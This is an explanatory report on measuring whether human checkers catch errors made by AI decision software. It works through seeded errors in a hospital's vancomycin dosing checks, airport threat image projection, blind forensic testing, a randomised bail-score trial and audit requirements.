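Airports have an extreme version of this problem, because bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that security staff get almost no feedback on whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. According to Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted in 1964 that people had often suggested similar methods for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

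The false threats typically appear in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to compare screeners fairly, since one screener may get easier images than another. To estimate reliability, they split each screener's results into two random halves and measured how closely the halves agreed. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores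 comes from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance.

Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener, 0.8 required 159 and 0.9 required 357. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining.

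They also compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the false threats. Scores on the false threats were therefore a good guide to which screeners were better, but they overstated how many real threats the screeners would catch.

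### How many seeded errors are enough?

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an organisation places in the workflow to test whether checkers catch it. The hospital could replace the software's vancomycin dose with a wrong one in about 3% of the cases that need a recalculation. At 90 recalculations a day, this would produce about 100 seeded errors in 37 days and take 27 minutes of pharmacists' time a day.

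If the pharmacists catch 80% of the errors, the precision of the result depends on how many there were:

| Seeded errors caught | Plausible range for the true detection rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many seeded errors. These ranges are valid only if each seeded error is a separate test. If the hospital uses the same five wrong doses 20 times each, the results mostly show how hard those five are to spot.

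A perfect score needs to be interpreted as cautiously as the error-free records in Utah. If pharmacists catch all of 300 seeded errors, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of seeded errors, so if pharmacists catch all of 30, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The share of errors a check must catch depends on how much an error costs. In the earlier example, a recalculation costs 400 and the software is wrong 5% of the time. If a wrong dose costs 10,000, using the software is worthwhile only if the recalculation catches more than 85% of errors. Catching 80 of 100 seeded errors suggests that the hospital is losing 25 per dose, though the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 70 to a gain of 10. If a wrong dose costs 100,000, the recalculation has to catch more than 98.5% of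 errors. To show that it does, the pharmacists would have to catch about 200 seeded errors in a row.

The hospital can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors it is missing. Suppose the pharmacists correctly reject 40 of the software's real doses in a month. If they catch 80% of wrong doses, there were about 50 wrong doses, and about 10 got through. The plausible range for the detection rate is 71% to 87%, so the number missed could be anywhere from about 6 to about 16.

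Ranking individual pharmacists takes much more data than testing the process as a whole. If ten pharmacists share the seeded errors, each will see about 100 a year. At the airport, 100 images were barely enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is too low to justify penalties. Punishing pharmacists for their scores would also give them a reason to warn one another about the tests.

### When seeded errors mislead

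Seeded errors are often easier to catch than real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, reports that screeners judged 34% of a sample of false threats to contain visible flaws, show an unrealistic situation or both. Familiarity may also make seeded errors easier to catch. The average score in Buser and colleagues' study rose over four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

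If pharmacists catch 90% of seeded errors but only 79% of real ones, the hospital will underestimate how many real errors get through. Suppose they reject 40 real errors. Based on the 90% rate, the hospital would estimate that they missed about four, but they would actually have missed about 11.

The hospital can make its seeded errors more realistic by copying mistakes the software has made. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which tests AI judgement in science, provides a method for building them. The tester first establishes the right answer independently, then introduces one known change. For example, a specialist could verify a vancomycin dose and then recalculate it with the patient's weight from last year. The protocol also compares how a checker performs under ordinary conditions and when explicitly told to look for errors. If pharmacists catch far more errors when told to look, their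 results on an announced test will be a poor guide to their routine checking.

Crime laboratories can make tests hard for their analysts to recognise. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center sends mock cases through its normal procedures. Staff studied how real evidence arrives in each section before designing the tests. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples, and analysts identified only 51 as tests.

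Seeding also makes errors more common, which tends to make people more alert. Airports use false threats partly for this reason. If the software is wrong about 0.5% of the time, seeding another 3% makes errors seven times as common. Pharmacists may then catch a smaller share of errors once seeding stops than they did during the test. The hospital should therefore keep seeding permanently instead of testing for one month a year.

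Immediate feedback has its own drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who expect only false threats may assume a bag is safe when they learn that the system didn't insert one. A pharmacist who rejects a dose and then sees "this was not a test" might likewise start to doubt a correct objection. The message should remind the pharmacist that the disagreement is real and still needs to be resolved.

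If the hospital tested only with wrong outputs, a pharmacist who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It should include unusual doses that it knows are right and count how many the pharmacists reject. It also has to count the cases in which a checker reaches no conclusion. In Neuman, Hundl and colleagues' *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), examiners at the Houston laboratory compared bullets and cartridge cases from 51 mock cases. None of their results was unsatisfactory, but they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive when the true answer was either "same gun" or "different guns". Some of the evidence was poor, so this caution may have been justified, but the laboratory would not have seen it by counting only wrong answers.

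### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

A seeded drug dose could injure a patient, unlike the airport's false bombs, which can't explode. The pharmacy system must therefore block every seeded dose automatically, whether or not the pharmacist notices it, and then display the software's real recommendation. The hospital should also exclude urgent cases from seeding, and stop seeding when the ward is so busy that an extra recalculation would delay treatment.

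Seeding shouldn't alter the patient's record, because another doctor might rely on it. On the ward, the hospital can change the recommended dose on the pharmacist's screen, but it can't safely enter a false kidney result. Using an invented patient would avoid this risk, but the pharmacist couldn't check the record by weighing the patient. The hospital can instead use a simulation to test how staff handle false records.

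An organisation can test for errors of omission by hiding one of the software's alerts from the pharmacist, as long as a second person has seen it and will act on it if the pharmacist doesn't.

Other professions also need barriers to keep test errors from causing harm. A law firm can add an invented case to an internal draft if its filing system blocks the document until someone removes the case. A benefits office can test an official with a wrong recommendation to stop a family's payments, but no letter should reach the family. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, suggests similar "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to test whether human review is meaningful.

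Staff should know that the hospital seeds errors, but not when. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known wrong cases in training, which would also let pharmacists see what the software's mistakes look like before the tests begin.

### Re-checking what people accepted

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that someone thought of. To find others, the hospital can have someone recheck a random sample of the doses its pharmacists released. Pharmacy Times (2003) describes a study in which pharmacists randomly checked 5,700 completed prescriptions that were waiting for customers and found errors in 4.2%.

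If 1% of released doses are wrong, the hospital has to re-check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes the second check catches every error. If it catches only 80%, the hospital has to re-check about 375.

As with the mammograms, the second checker shouldn't know what the first one decided. Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this rule for firearms. On the ward, the hospital should mix some rejected doses into the sample, because otherwise the second checker will know that a colleague approved everything in it. Where possible, the second checker should also use evidence that the first one didn't have, such as a blood test taken after the dose.

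Re-checking a sample of released doses measures how many errors remain. To estimate its pharmacists' detection rate, the hospital also needs to know how many errors they caught. Suppose they correctly reject 80 wrong doses and release 2,000 others. If a re-check of 300 released doses finds three errors, about 20 of the 2,000 are wrong, and the pharmacists caught about 80% of the total. But with only three errors found, the true number of wrong doses released could be anywhere from about 5 to 60, which puts the detection rate between 57% and 94%. Seeding 100 errors gives a more precise estimate, although seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

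The hospital should use both seeded errors and re-checks. If pharmacists catch 95% of seeded errors but, judging by the re-checks, only 60% of real ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy or of the wrong kind. The hospital can then use the errors found in re-checks as the next seeded errors.

### Do patients and defendants end up with better decisions?

Even a check that catches most errors may not improve the final decisions, because people may also reject correct answers or spend time they could have used better. The most direct test is to assign cases at random to be handled with or without the check and compare the results.

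*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied a score that predicts whether people under arrest will miss court or commit another crime. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the score and its recommendation for some bail hearings, chosen at random. The judge could release the person without a deposit or require cash bail.

If a judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it, so the number of unnecessary bail decisions is unknown. Random assignment lets the researchers calculate the difference in these errors between the two groups without knowing either total, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, judges with the score release 20 fewer of these people without bail than judges without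 the score. They must then have required unnecessary bail from 20 more.

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the decisions were no more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. An organisation that measured only how often staff used the system's advice would have seen the rise in agreement and might have mistaken it for a benefit.

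A hospital could use the same design to test the check. For doses where it isn't clear that a recalculation is worth the time, it could require one for a random half of patients and compare how many in each half have a safe blood level afterwards. If recalculation reduced unsafe levels from 5% to 1%, about 280 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall in permanent kidney damage from 0.5% to 0.1% would take about 2,900 in each group, so for rare harms the hospital would get an answer much sooner by using seeded errors.

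### When people get used to the system

Results from the first month of a trial may not last, because people learn to trust a system, to ignore it or to tell when it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a hospital measures the share of right doses on day 60 of a trial:

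| Pharmacist's use of the software | Right doses on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Never | 75% |
| First use on day 60 | 85% |
| Every day, including day 60 | 80% |
| Every day until day 60, then without it | 70% |

Pharmacists using the software for the first time do 10 percentage points better than those without it, which is the immediate effect. Pharmacists who are used to the software do 5 points worse with it than newcomers, which is the habituation effect. The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 5 points. The skilling effect is a loss of 5 points, measured by comparing regular users who lose the software with people who never had it. The colonoscopy study in Poland tried to measure the skilling effect, but without random assignment.

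Comparing only regular users with non-users would show the 5-point gain but not the other changes. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to use the system throughout, some never to use it, and others either to start or to stop at different times. With five time points, even the simplest version needs at least ten people, and precise estimates need many more. The software must also stay the same throughout the trial, which a vendor may not allow.

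In their models, trials that randomise each case, as the bail study did, give biased results if people come to rely on the advice too much, tire of it or learn when to follow it. For example, a pharmacist who sees the software's dose for half of the patients gets less used to it than one who sees it for every patient. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in later cases. An earlier analysis of the bail trial found no evidence of such an effect, but the test may have been too weak to detect one.

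A hospital that can't run a long trial can still plant errors of similar difficulty in the first and sixth months and compare the detection rates. If the rate fell, the hospital would know that its check had become weaker, though not whether habituation was the cause.

### Checklists and tests of compliance

Regulators have to decide what evidence of effective oversight to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance with the human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act. An auditor might use a checklist to confirm that staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have staff oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

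Checklists take little effort, but a ward could satisfy every item and still catch only 20% of wrong doses. Tests measure how many errors the checks catch, but they require people who can design and interpret experiments, and the results may not apply in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry that small companies can't afford such tests. They also point out that a test requires a known right answer, which may not exist when the question is whether a decision was fair.

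Where the stakes are high, it would be better to always require a test than to run one only when the checklist gives an unclear result, as some have suggested. A checklist can also give a clear pass to a check that doesn't work, which is more dangerous than an unclear result. The checklist could be used alone where any harm would be minor and reversible. Seeded errors make testing easier because staff can take the test during their normal work.

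An organisation should test whether its checks get errors corrected, not just noticed. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. If a pharmacist notices a wrong dose but a manager insists on releasing it, the hospital should count that as a failure.

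Verification Coverage, the measure that Konrad and colleagues propose in place of a demand for explanations, covers the wider system around a check. It asks whether six things are present for each use of an AI system:

- domain coverage, meaning that the system works only on the kinds of case it has authorisation for;
- verifier strength, meaning that there is an adequate way to check its outputs;
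- monitoring maturity, meaning that the organisation can detect failures and declining performance;
- accountability clarity, meaning that a named person or organisation is responsible;
- contestability, meaning that people can obtain reasons and appeal;
- revocation readiness, meaning that the organisation has decided in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the system.

Each of the six parts scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is the lowest of them. If the hospital has everything except a rule for withdrawing the dosing software, it scores 0 and shouldn't use the software. This means excellent accuracy tests can't make up for a missing appeal process.

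Like a checklist, however, the measure can give the same score to checks of different quality. A recalculation that catches 80% of errors and one that catches 99% could both score 1 for verifier strength, although only the second may be good enough when the stakes are high. Konrad and colleagues state that the measure is "not a validated universal scalar score", and their ratings of medicine, credit and other fields are illustrations rather than measurements. To validate it, researchers would have to show that systems with better scores let fewer errors through or do less harm. Until then, it is useful for finding gaps, but a full score doesn't show that the checks work.

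### What an auditor needs

An auditor can't calculate a detection rate from a list of approvals. The log should cover a random sample of all outputs, including those that nobody checked. Besides the doses, inputs, names and reasons that the hospital's rule already records, it should contain:

- the software's version, and a note of any case in which it gave no output;
- the source of each input;
- the kind of check, and whether another AI system helped with it;
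- whether the output was a seeded error, in a file that ward staff can't open;
- any error that someone found later, how serious it was and how long it took to find.

Organisations can easily neglect to track how long defects go undiscovered. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for companies that use AI in their own research, recommends reporting both the share of outputs with defects and the time until someone discovered them, separated by severity. If the worst errors a check misses take months to appear, the check may look better than it is until then.

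People whose work depends on the results shouldn't design the tests. A ward manager who wants a high detection rate has a reason to choose easy errors, and so does the software's vendor. In Houston, the laboratory's quality division creates the mock cases, and case managers act as intermediaries between the people who request tests and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes this separation as necessary for blind testing. The hospital's quality department could play the same role, with pharmacists from another hospital writing the seeded errors.

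An outside auditor should then inspect the original logs, compare the seeded errors with real ones and repeat some of the re-checks. Konrad and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could be a regulator, an accredited auditor, a public-interest organisation or an independent technical evaluator, and would have to disclose conflicts of interest. The ICO expects human reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions. The auditor should send the results to someone who has the power to suspend the dosing software, and the hospital should set the detection rate that would trigger a suspension before the test begins.
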